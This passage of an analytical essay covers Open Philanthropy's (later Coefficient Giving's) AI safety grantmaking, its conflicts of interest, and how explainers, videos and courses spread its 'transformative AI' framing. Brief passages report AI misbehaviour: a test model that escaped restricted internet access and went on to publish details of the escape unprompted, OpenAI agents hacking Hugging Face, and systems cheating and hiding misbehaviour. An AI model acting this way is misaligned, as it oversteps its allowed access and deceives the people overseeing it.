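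The defender was also asked what the board seat had achieved, and replied that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. If the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, most of the grant's value had to come from the seat, and $30 million is a lot to pay for one director's influence when its effect is so hard to prove.

Karnofsky was still co-chief executive when Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, asked him about grants that might do harm. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad if nothing else changes. But he thought OpenAI had also set good precedents, and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He disagreed that the grant to OpenAI had done more harm than good, and said it was partly meant to secure a say in the company's early decisions. Whether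 the grant did more harm than good remains open, because his comparison with a hypothetical rival can't be tested.

### The appeal for more funders

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy made the direct request that Karnofsky had postponed in 2018. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by chief executive Alexander Berger and director of partnerships Liz Givens, is addressed to people who can give at least $250,000 a year. It offers them free advice and a list of grants chosen to suit them. Berger and Givens said they could usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures was still willing to make.

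It may seem strange that an experienced funder would leave its best opportunities to newcomers. Berger and Givens gave several reasons:

- **Good Ventures turns some good grants down.** Some conservative groups that could be influential on AI policy, for example, may not suit it.
- **The source of the money matters in politics.** A group on the right benefits from donors on the right, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors.
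- **Many groups want to limit their dependence on one funder.** A new donor's money can therefore allow Good Ventures to give more.
- **One large funder has blind spots.** Others can make different bets.

The third reason works like a matching offer. Suppose a group wants no more than half its money to come from Good Ventures and has raised $1 million from other donors. Good Ventures can then give up to $1 million, for a total budget of $2 million. If a new donor gives $500,000, Good Ventures can also add $500,000, and the budget rises to $3 million. Half of that increase, however, is money Good Ventures could have spent on something else.

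Berger and Givens published no calculation for the "two to five times" figure, so donors have to take it on trust. The reasons behind it are believable, but they apply best to policy groups and much less well to a laboratory that needs computers.

Berger and Givens also estimated that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. This implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's own commitments to technical safety, security and building the field came to $168 million in 2024, or 22–37% of that total, excluding any grants it counted separately. Berger and Givens said this made funding too concentrated.

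They admitted that Open Philanthropy had been slow to act on its belief that better AI systems were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was "playing catch-up". They were glad that an independent fund had been paying for some of this work in the meantime. The admission shows that the organisation moved too slowly by its own standards, though it doesn't prove Yudkowsky's charge that late forecasts held back its spending.

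In 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff could not point to any tangible impact from their AI grants, but by 2025 they had a long list. Government institutes used tests that Open Philanthropy had funded to check whether AI models could help with hacking or biology. Redwood Research had developed ways to keep AI systems safe even if they try to get around their supervisors, and the UK's AI Security Institute had taken up the idea. MATS, a training programme, reported that 80% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety and security. These are real achievements, but they mostly show that people used the tools and took the jobs, and nobody knows how much they have reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

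### A new name and much larger grants

The following month Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The old name had confused people, including journalists who thought the organisation was part of OpenAI, but it changed the name mainly to show that it now worked for many donors. It turned its programmes into funds that others could support individually, and most of its AI work went into a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. The staff accepted that letting donors choose a fund might mean the money was not divided between causes as they would like.

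Outside donors had by then given more than $300 million on its advice over about two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, but mostly to global health. The AI money still came largely from Tuna and Moskovitz, and it was growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for technical safety, security and building the field:

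| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone |

So it committed over three times as much in one month as it had given to AI in all the years up to early 2019. It also kept funding other causes. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation had directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, which puts this AI work at about a third of the total or less. Its largest grant ever, announced that same August, was $212 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell added $64 million, and Coefficient Giving (2026) announced the two together.

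The funder's largest AI safety grant was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research. Redwood was to receive more than $70 million over two years. The staff also made decisions much faster. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the staff, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, got $10 million to start an institute that would encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

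Coefficient Giving said it still expected to turn down many proposals, including good ones. Quick decisions make sense if transformative AI may be only a few years away, because a perfect grant in 2030 could come too late. But they leave less time to notice a bad idea. The organisation also now publishes its full reasoning for fewer grants than it did in 2015, so outsiders are less able to catch mistakes.

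By September 2026 Coefficient Giving was short of people rather than money. That month it launched Project Tailwind, a public call for founders of new AI safety organisations, with a reward for anyone who referred a successful one. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with other industries that can do serious harm. Aviation has accident investigators, medicine has regulators who oversee trials, and finance has independent auditors, but until recently AI had no such institutions. This comparison is easier for an outsider to follow than arguments about superintelligence. But most of these institutions get their power from law, and a philanthropist who funds an investigator can't force a company to give that investigator access.

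### How the pitch changed

The early quotations below come from Karnofsky's posts of May 2016, apart from the one on regulation, which comes from the 2015 cause report. The later ones come from the September 2026 announcement, except that Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, supplied the words on regulation in 2025. (Emily Oehlsen is the organisation's president.)

| | 2015–16 | 2025–26 |
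|---|---|---|
| Probability of transformative AI | "At least 10%" within 20 years | It may come "within the next few years" |
| Urgency | Start now, because a research field takes years to grow | Much of the work "urgently needs doing" |
| Regulation | Calling for it would be "premature" | Governments have a "crucial role to play" |
| Main doubt | Tractability was the "biggest reservation" | "Uncertain about these projections" |

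The 2026 announcement is more urgent than Karnofsky's pitch but less exact. Karnofsky gave a minimum probability and a date, which people could criticise. The announcement gives no probability and refers to the changing views of "many experts". But donors no longer have to rely on a list of problems known only to Karnofsky's friends, because the evidence now includes AI companies' revenue and software that writes its own code, which anyone can look up.

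Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the 2016 forecast had seemed bold but now looked accurate or even conservative. They correctly gave it as "at least" 10% in their main text, but as 10% in a footnote. Since the organisation's own leaders sometimes left out "at least", other readers probably do too.

The funder's position on regulation changed less than it seems. Berger and Oehlsen wanted governments to act against the worst risks, and cited a California law on AI safety as an example of valuable policy work. But they wanted rules proportionate to the danger, and often found proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. In 2016, Karnofsky had similarly worried mainly about hasty rules for low-risk systems.

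The staff also hedge differently than in 2016, when Karnofsky wondered whether early work would be of any use. One team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, now plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other teams choose work that would be useful across a range of arrival dates. The leader of the AI programme thought most of the work would be worthwhile even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive.

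### Friends and family at Anthropic

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah helped write the list of open problems behind the 2016 forecast. They later co-founded Anthropic with Daniela Amodei, who is married to Karnofsky, and four others. Karnofsky was working there by mid-2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated the risk of catastrophe in his work for Open Philanthropy, announced that year that he was moving there too. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

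Some of the people who first persuaded Open Philanthropy that AI might change the world have become rich because investors now agree. That money can't be why they said so in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. Karnofsky told his readers then that these advisers were his friends, and the OpenAI disclosure was more personal than most foundations would publish. Readers can take such disclosures as a reason to be careful, but can't learn from them how different the advice would have been if it had come from strangers.

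The conflict of interest matters more for what these people have said since. Someone with a stake in Anthropic gains if people believe that AI will be powerful and that careful companies should lead its development, and loses if governments stop everyone from building it. Their opinions on how much freedom AI companies should have deserve more suspicion than their forecasts of rapid progress, which outsiders can check and which have held up well. Events are less likely to show in time whether the opinions are right.

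Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and could make money if they succeed. In October 2026 it promised to donate any shares it receives from these investments to a malaria charity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the promise is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in these companies. The promise does not cover shares that belong to former staff, their families or other donors.

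### When the money comes from AI companies

Many of the new donors whom Coefficient Giving hopes to advise work for AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, and Anthropic itself has pledged 5% of its stock, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing price. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. That would be an increase of about 6% on the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025, by the count quoted in Fortune (2026). Even a fortieth of the new money would give AI safety, a small field, another $1 billion a year.

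Not all of the money will go to AI. Fortune also describes dinners at AI companies where staff discuss farm animals, and a campaign among donors that raised $2.3 million for animal charities. But Coefficient Giving thinks enough money may arrive to justify expanding AI safety groups now, since the groups need time to hire before they can spend larger sums well.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that if the people who check AI companies depend on gifts of those companies' shares, their budgets rise and fall with the share price. Redwood's work for OpenAI shows why the source of funding matters. After a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. Redwood could do that work partly because Coefficient Giving paid for it with money that came mostly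 from Facebook. An investigator whose donors held OpenAI shares would have had a reason to go easy on the company, or to be hard on it if they held Anthropic shares instead.

Others ask whether anyone should have this much influence. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* presents a debate between Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist who studies philanthropy's place in a democracy. Its introduction notes that the technology industry has a mixed record with sudden wealth. In 2017, one of GiveWell's donors asked Karnofsky a milder form of this question, whether funding policy work bypassed democracy. He answered that Open Philanthropy mostly supported people with no powerful lobby of their own, and was never "the big gorilla in the room". That defence was reasonable when Open Philanthropy gave away $100 million a year, but it is less convincing for a funder that commits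 over $1 billion a year to AI safety alone.

Berger and Givens argued that where a policy group's money comes from affects how people see it. By the same reasoning, a gift from an Anthropic employee could make a group less credible when it recommends rules for AI companies. Donors can reduce the problem by selling their shares before they give, or by letting someone independent choose the grants. Coefficient Giving is the obvious candidate to choose them, but it has its own long history with Anthropic's founders.

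## How other explainers took up the framing

Many people first encountered Open Philanthropy's arguments about AI in someone else's article, video or course. Some creators cited Karnofsky or his colleagues, while others made similar arguments without naming a source. Several received funding from Open Philanthropy, so the similarities can have more than one cause.

Evidence that one text influenced another can take these forms, from strongest to weakest:

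- **A citation.** The later text names the earlier one as its source.
- **A borrowed definition.** It defines a term in the same words, or sets the same test.
- **A reproduced argument.** It follows the same steps, often with the same examples.
- **A likeness.** It reaches a similar conclusion by its own route.

An explainer that closely resembles Karnofsky's writing may only share a source with it. He made "few-to-no claims to originality" when he introduced the 2021 series on Cold Takes. His reading list, *Key sources for the "most important century" series*, includes work by Bostrom and *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about threats to humanity's survival. A writer who warns of extinction may have got the idea from either of them, or from Yudkowsky. Many people have also compared AI with the steam engine. Better evidence of borrowing is an unusual detail,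 such as measuring the progress of science by counting pages in Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries.

### A common word and a technical term

Use of the word "transformative" is weak evidence that a writer took up Open Philanthropy's framing, because companies and governments were already using the word loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an academic paper, collected examples from Deloitte, PricewaterhouseCoopers and the White House, which had announced that AI was "quickly transforming American life and American business". It was unclear how large a change any of them meant. Partly for this reason, Muehlhauser wrote his note on the term to show that Open Philanthropy meant something much bigger than what people usually call a "4th industrial revolution".

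Our World in Data, a website of statistics and essays on global problems, clearly borrowed the term "transformative AI". Its founder, Max Roser, published *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* there in December 2022. He defined the term with Karnofsky's looser phrase from 2021, about a "qualitatively different future", and compared transformative AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. An endnote credits Karnofsky's posts of 2021 and 2016, and adds Cotra's definition in terms of economic growth. But the main text attributes the phrase only to "researchers". A reader who skipped the notes would take it for ordinary scientific usage and not learn that it came from a funder.

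Karnofsky had used the idea to show donors and future colleagues what was at stake. Roser used it to get citizens interested, so that a "small elite" of engineers and entrepreneurs would not decide everything. He also wrote more about harm that had already happened, such as in the Netherlands, where authorities using an AI system wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021.

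Roser did use one of Open Philanthropy's three tests, neglectedness. Ord had estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on the alignment problem in 2020. Companies invested $153 billion in AI that year, at least 3,000 times as much. Roser concluded, as effective altruists do, that one more person could make a real difference in such a neglected field. To explain the alignment problem itself, he relied on Stuart Russell, and he recommended a book by Brian Christian and an article from 80,000 Hours.

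*Beyond the AI Hype*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), quotes the 2016 definition beside several rivals, one of which requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". It also changes Karnofsky's test about work. In its version, AI would "account for" most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages, whereas Karnofsky had asked whether AI *could* do that work at a similar cost. AI might pass his test years before employers replaced anybody, so a government watching for CFG's version would get its warning much later.

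BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free courses on AI safety, had a 2025 course called *Intro to Transformative AI*. Its governance course assigned *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* in a unit called *The Promise and Perils of AI*. By December 2026 most newcomers started with *AGI Strategy* instead. BlueDot promises to examine why the arrival of AGI could be "one of the most consequential periods in human history", which is close to Karnofsky's claim but easier to defend. AGI is also what AI companies call the technology they are trying to build.

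When an explainer resembles Open Philanthropy's writing but uses none of its terms, it is harder to tell whether the framing was borrowed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* begins with hunter-gatherers 15,000 years ago, who could not have imagined cities or aeroplanes, and presents AI as a possible breakthrough like the plough or the steam engine. Karnofsky made the same comparison in 2016, but anyone who knows some history could think of it.

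### The special century on film and in the news

Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about AI and related ideas, turned the 2021 series into a film that follows it more closely than any other explainer does. According to the published script, Matthew Barnett wrote most of it, Cotra wrote several paragraphs, and Karnofsky reviewed it and suggested changes. Cotra and Karnofsky were both on Open Philanthropy's staff. The film uses Asimov's page counts, Roodman's date of 2047, the Duplicator from *Calvin and Hobbes* and biological anchors.

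Barnett also added the examples of Adam Smith and Thomas Malthus, who both lived at the start of the industrial revolution and assumed that the future would resemble the past. Smith thought people would hardly ever abolish slavery entirely, but Britain outlawed it a few decades later. Malthus expected England's growing population to end in famine, but food became more plentiful.

The film explains accelerating growth with a pile of gold. At midnight the pile is a single piece, and it doubles at noon, at 6 p.m., at 9 p.m. and at 10.30 p.m. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so they all fit into one day:

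12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 hours.

The pile becomes infinite at the following midnight. This illustration is easier to follow than Roodman's equation, but it exaggerates his result. In his estimate, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last, not 50%, and at that rate the pile would take about 38 hours to become infinite. The film does warn viewers not to take 2047 too seriously.

80,000 Hours also retold the argument about growth, attributing it to Karnofsky, in *This could be the most important century*. It told its audience that a boring future might be impossible, and that anyone who expected one had not looked closely enough at how such a future would work.

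The series reached a much wider public on 5 October 2021, three weeks after it ended, when the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Karnofsky on his podcast. The episode's title, "How to Do the Most Good", mentions neither AI nor the century, and the interview starts with GiveWell and mosquito nets. Klein (2021), in *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, warned listeners that the conversation would go to "some very strange places". He said he had "a lot of trouble believing" some of the predictions, but thought it useful to consider them as an exercise in keeping several possible futures in mind. Karnofsky was asking for considerably more than that. Klein also said that effective altruism had influenced him strongly and that he had given much of his money through GiveWell, so he already trusted his guest.

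In April 2023 TED-Ed, which makes short educational animations, released *The most important century in human history*, a video with almost the same title as the series. Its description credits a collaboration with the Forethought Foundation and does not mention Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy. Forethought was MacAskill's research organisation, and MacAskill had argued at length against the claim that we live at the most influential time in history.

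The TED-Ed video asks whether this might be the most important century. It starts with earlier contenders, such as the centuries of Alexander the Great's conquests and the rise of Islam, then covers nuclear war, pandemics, AGI and the danger that AGI might lock in humanity's values. By one count it had about 335,000 views. The title suggests that Karnofsky's phrase had spread, at least among effective altruists. The contents are weaker evidence of his influence, because MacAskill also wrote about extinction and value lock-in.

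Much of the influence ran from economists to Open Philanthropy. The film credits the idea of ever-faster growth to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, written long before Roodman or Davidson took up the subject. Later, some influence ran the other way. A 2023 reading list for an AI governance course includes a review of the arguments for explosive growth by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who took up the question Davidson had asked two years earlier.

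### Misalignment in articles and courses

80,000 Hours acknowledges its debts more openly than most. A note to 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, its main article on AI risk in 2026, says that the article "draws heavily" on two of Carlsmith's reports and that Cotra's essay about the child with a company also influenced it. The argument has five parts, four of which correspond to Carlsmith's premises:

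| 80,000 Hours | Carlsmith |
|---|---|
| People will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals | Such systems are affordable, and developers have strong incentives to build them |
| These systems may seek power over people | Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build |
| They could succeed, and that would be an existential catastrophe | Humanity permanently loses power, which is an existential catastrophe |
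| People might build them without enough safeguards | Some systems in use seek power and do great damage |
| Work on the problem is neglected and tractable | No equivalent |

Even the three properties of the dangerous systems are nearly the same. The fifth claim comes from the tests that effective altruists in general use to judge causes, so it isn't evidence that 80,000 Hours copied Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, the same year Karnofsky made it a priority, and people at the two organisations talked so much that they could have influenced each other.

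80,000 Hours reports Carlsmith's estimates and the very wide range of his reviewers' answers but, unlike Carlsmith, it does not give a probability for each of its own claims or multiply them into a total. This avoids giving readers a falsely precise answer, but it makes it harder for them to see which claim the conclusion depends on most.

The article opens with an incident in which a researcher, Sam Bowman, was eating a sandwich in a park when he got an email from an Anthropic model that was supposed to have almost no internet access. Testers had told the model to escape and write to him, but it also published details of the escape on public websites, which nobody had told it to do. When 80,000 Hours introduced an earlier version in 2025, it explained that its 2022 article had made a mostly theoretical case and that the 2025 version included recent evidence.

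Citing incidents is an improvement, because readers can check them more easily than a chain of premises. But the incidents support only part of the argument, as 80,000 Hours itself says. It has seen AI systems cheat, get around restrictions and try to hide their misbehaviour, but no substantial evidence that they pursue open-ended long-term goals or systematically try to undermine human control. For those claims, readers still depend on the kind of reasoning that Carlsmith and Cotra offered in 2021.

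The claim that AI risk is neglected is also weaker than it was in 2016, when Karnofsky described a nearly empty field. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, and now thinks the number is a few thousand. The field is still small, and 80,000 Hours points out that a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has between 3,000 and 4,000 employees.

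Course syllabuses give a fairly exact measure of influence, because someone has to decide what students must read. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, compiled the best-known early one. The 2022 version of his *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* required Karnofsky's summary of biological anchors in the first week, but advised students not to spend too much of their discussion on dates. In the week on misaligned goals, a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was required, while readings by Cotra and Carlsmith were optional.

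A student who did only the required work would therefore have learned from Open Philanthropy when AI might arrive, and mostly from other people why it might be dangerous. But the required authors in the first three weeks included Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who had both advised Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser, who later worked there.

A governance course the following year relied more on Karnofsky. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's copy of the readings, has three of his posts among the core texts, on why safety is hard to measure, the race between developers, and what AI companies could do to help. It also includes a list of policy ideas by Muehlhauser. The strategy curriculum of MATS, the training programme for researchers, begins with Karnofsky's account of transformative AI, followed by Scott Alexander's essay about biological anchors.

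By 2026, BlueDot Impact's syllabus covered recent events alongside the older texts. The current version has a session on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and one on objections to the course's own argument.

Governments' advisers have taken up the worry about misalignment more than the term "transformative AI". 80,000 Hours notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, treats "loss of control" as a category of risk. Open Philanthropy funded Bengio's research early on, but he could have got the idea from many other people, including his colleague Russell.

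### Which explainers the funder paid

Several of these producers received money from the funder they were helping to explain. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation was already the largest funder of 80,000 Hours in 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* describes a contract with Kurzgesagt, a German studio with one of the largest educational channels on YouTube, to make videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future. Open Philanthropy does not usually publish such contracts, so there may be others.

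Longterm Wiki's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*, a copy of the grant record, describes a second contract, for videos on platforms such as TikTok. Only some of the videos would touch on those subjects. The wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production* covers a studio that made animated introductions to effective altruism. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* names AI risk as one of the subjects of Rational Animations' films.

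| Recipient | Date | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzgesagt | December 2021 | $2.65 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Kurzgesagt | March 2022 | $2.98 million | Longterm Wiki |
| Kurzgesagt | May 2023 | $1.7 million | Longterm Wiki |
| Should We Studio | January 2022 | $2.32 million | Longterm Wiki |
| Should We Studio (final grant) | October 2023 | $245,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Rational Animations | May 2023 | $1 million | Open Philanthropy |
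| Rational Animations | February 2024 | $1.5 million | Good Ventures |
| Tarbell Fellowship, for journalists | September 2023 | $999,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| BlueDot Impact | August 2024 | $4.98 million | Open Philanthropy |
| BlueDot Impact | After August 2024 | $25.65 million | Good Ventures |

These payments come to about $44 million, more than two thirds of it for BlueDot's courses. The total leaves out 80,000 Hours and earlier grants to BlueDot and Rational Animations. Amounts can also change after publication, as when Open Philanthropy first listed the Tarbell grant at $575,000 and later raised the figure.

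The order of events gives some idea of the funding's influence. Open Philanthropy first supported Rational Animations in November 2021, and the channel wrote its film about the series in 2022, with comments on the script from Karnofsky, the series' author and the funder's co-chief executive. The film is therefore not independent evidence that his argument is good. Ngo's syllabus, by contrast, required Karnofsky's summary in 2022, before the earliest support for BlueDot mentioned in the funder's later announcements, which dates from July 2023.

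There is no sign that Open Philanthropy paid Klein or TED-Ed, two of the most prominent adopters of the framing. In journalism, personal ties may have mattered more than grants. Kelsey Piper was writing for Vox when she started the blog Planned Obsolescence with Cotra.

### Firewalls and the journalists' fellowship

The Tarbell Fellowship places journalists in newsrooms and pays them to report on AI. It has supported reporting at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times, according to Roush's *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (2025). In 2025 OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a Tarbell fellow's article that mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders. NBC had disclosed the connection, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged in an otherwise critical piece, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

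Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms had "complete autonomy". In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell described a "strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write, and argued that the attacks on its journalists showed why such funding was necessary. Transformer, Tarbell's publication about AI, states in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that it remains editorially independent. Kurzgesagt lists Open Philanthropy among its partners and calls its videos "independently produced".

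A firewall of this kind can stop a donor from changing an article, but the donor can still choose to fund writers who already think AI is an important subject. Tarbell says it selects fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, whatever their opinions, which would reduce the problem. Even so, a newspaper that gets an AI reporter for free will publish more about AI than it otherwise would, so the donor increases coverage of the subject without changing any article.

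### Explainers that begin somewhere else

Karnofsky usually began with how much AI might change and came to the danger later, but others start with the danger. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies signed it. The statement gives no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed about all three could sign. These omissions also mean that readers learn that serious people are worried, but not why.

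In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt with no fixed end because he did not expect researchers to solve alignment in time. Neither proposal fits well with Karnofsky's call to vigilance. Readers who want something to support will find a pause easier to grasp than advice to be ready, but calling for one requires being much surer of the danger.

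Other writers concentrate on harm that AI does now, such as discrimination by race or sex. They don't need a forecast, because they can name the people who lost their benefits or jobs, but they have less to say about systems that haven't been built yet. Roser uses examples of both present and future harm and treats them as parts of one problem. For reports on present harm, he refers readers to the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York.

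### Did the money narrow the debate?

In October 2023 Politico accused Open Philanthropy of steering American policy. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some fellows worked for politicians who were already negotiating over AI laws.

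Bordelon reported worries that the fellows' interest in catastrophe might crowd out other problems and might benefit the AI companies with ties to the network. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert and repeated the critics' fear that Congress would neglect more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. A week after the Politico article, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that the city had several new, well-funded AI think tanks and that most of them had links to effective altruism.

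The charge of helping AI companies is the weaker of the two. Matsakis found that some of the new groups wanted limits on the development of advanced models, and those limits would first restrict companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply, so the critics could still be right about a particular proposal, but they would need evidence about that proposal beyond the ties themselves.

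The complaint about priorities has more merit. The funder openly favoured some subjects and paid to train people to work on them. In 2016 Karnofsky ranked job losses below catastrophes. The unit on harm in BlueDot's 2026 course has sessions on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, but no session title mentions employment or discrimination.

That still doesn't show that anyone else fell silent. Politico wrote only, in a subheading, that the network was "potentially boxing out other worries". To show that it did, a critic would need to identify a bill or hearing about present harms that failed because a fellow had directed attention elsewhere. That effect is more plausible in a small congressional office, where one adviser may handle all of a senator's technology policy, than in public debate as a whole.

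Academic critics of large foundations, such as Rob Reich, object to the power these foundations hold, however donors use it. Open Philanthropy could reply that it invited disagreement through the reviews of Carlsmith's report and the AI Worldviews Contest. Both showed real openness, but the arguments were among specialists. Its money for popular videos and introductory courses went mainly to people who shared its concerns, so a newcomer would hear much more from them than from sceptics like Thorstad.

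None of the figures here comes from an experiment that could show how much these explainers changed what people believe. View counts and alumni totals, such as the 12,000 people BlueDot says it has trained, measure how many people an explainer reached. The surveys that 80,000 Hours cites measure opinions, and in one from 2023, 70% of AI researchers wanted more priority for safety research. But those results don't show where the respondents got their opinions, and the release of ChatGPT the year before may have influenced them. A suitable experiment would show a film or an essay to a random half of a group, then ask everyone the same questions some weeks later.
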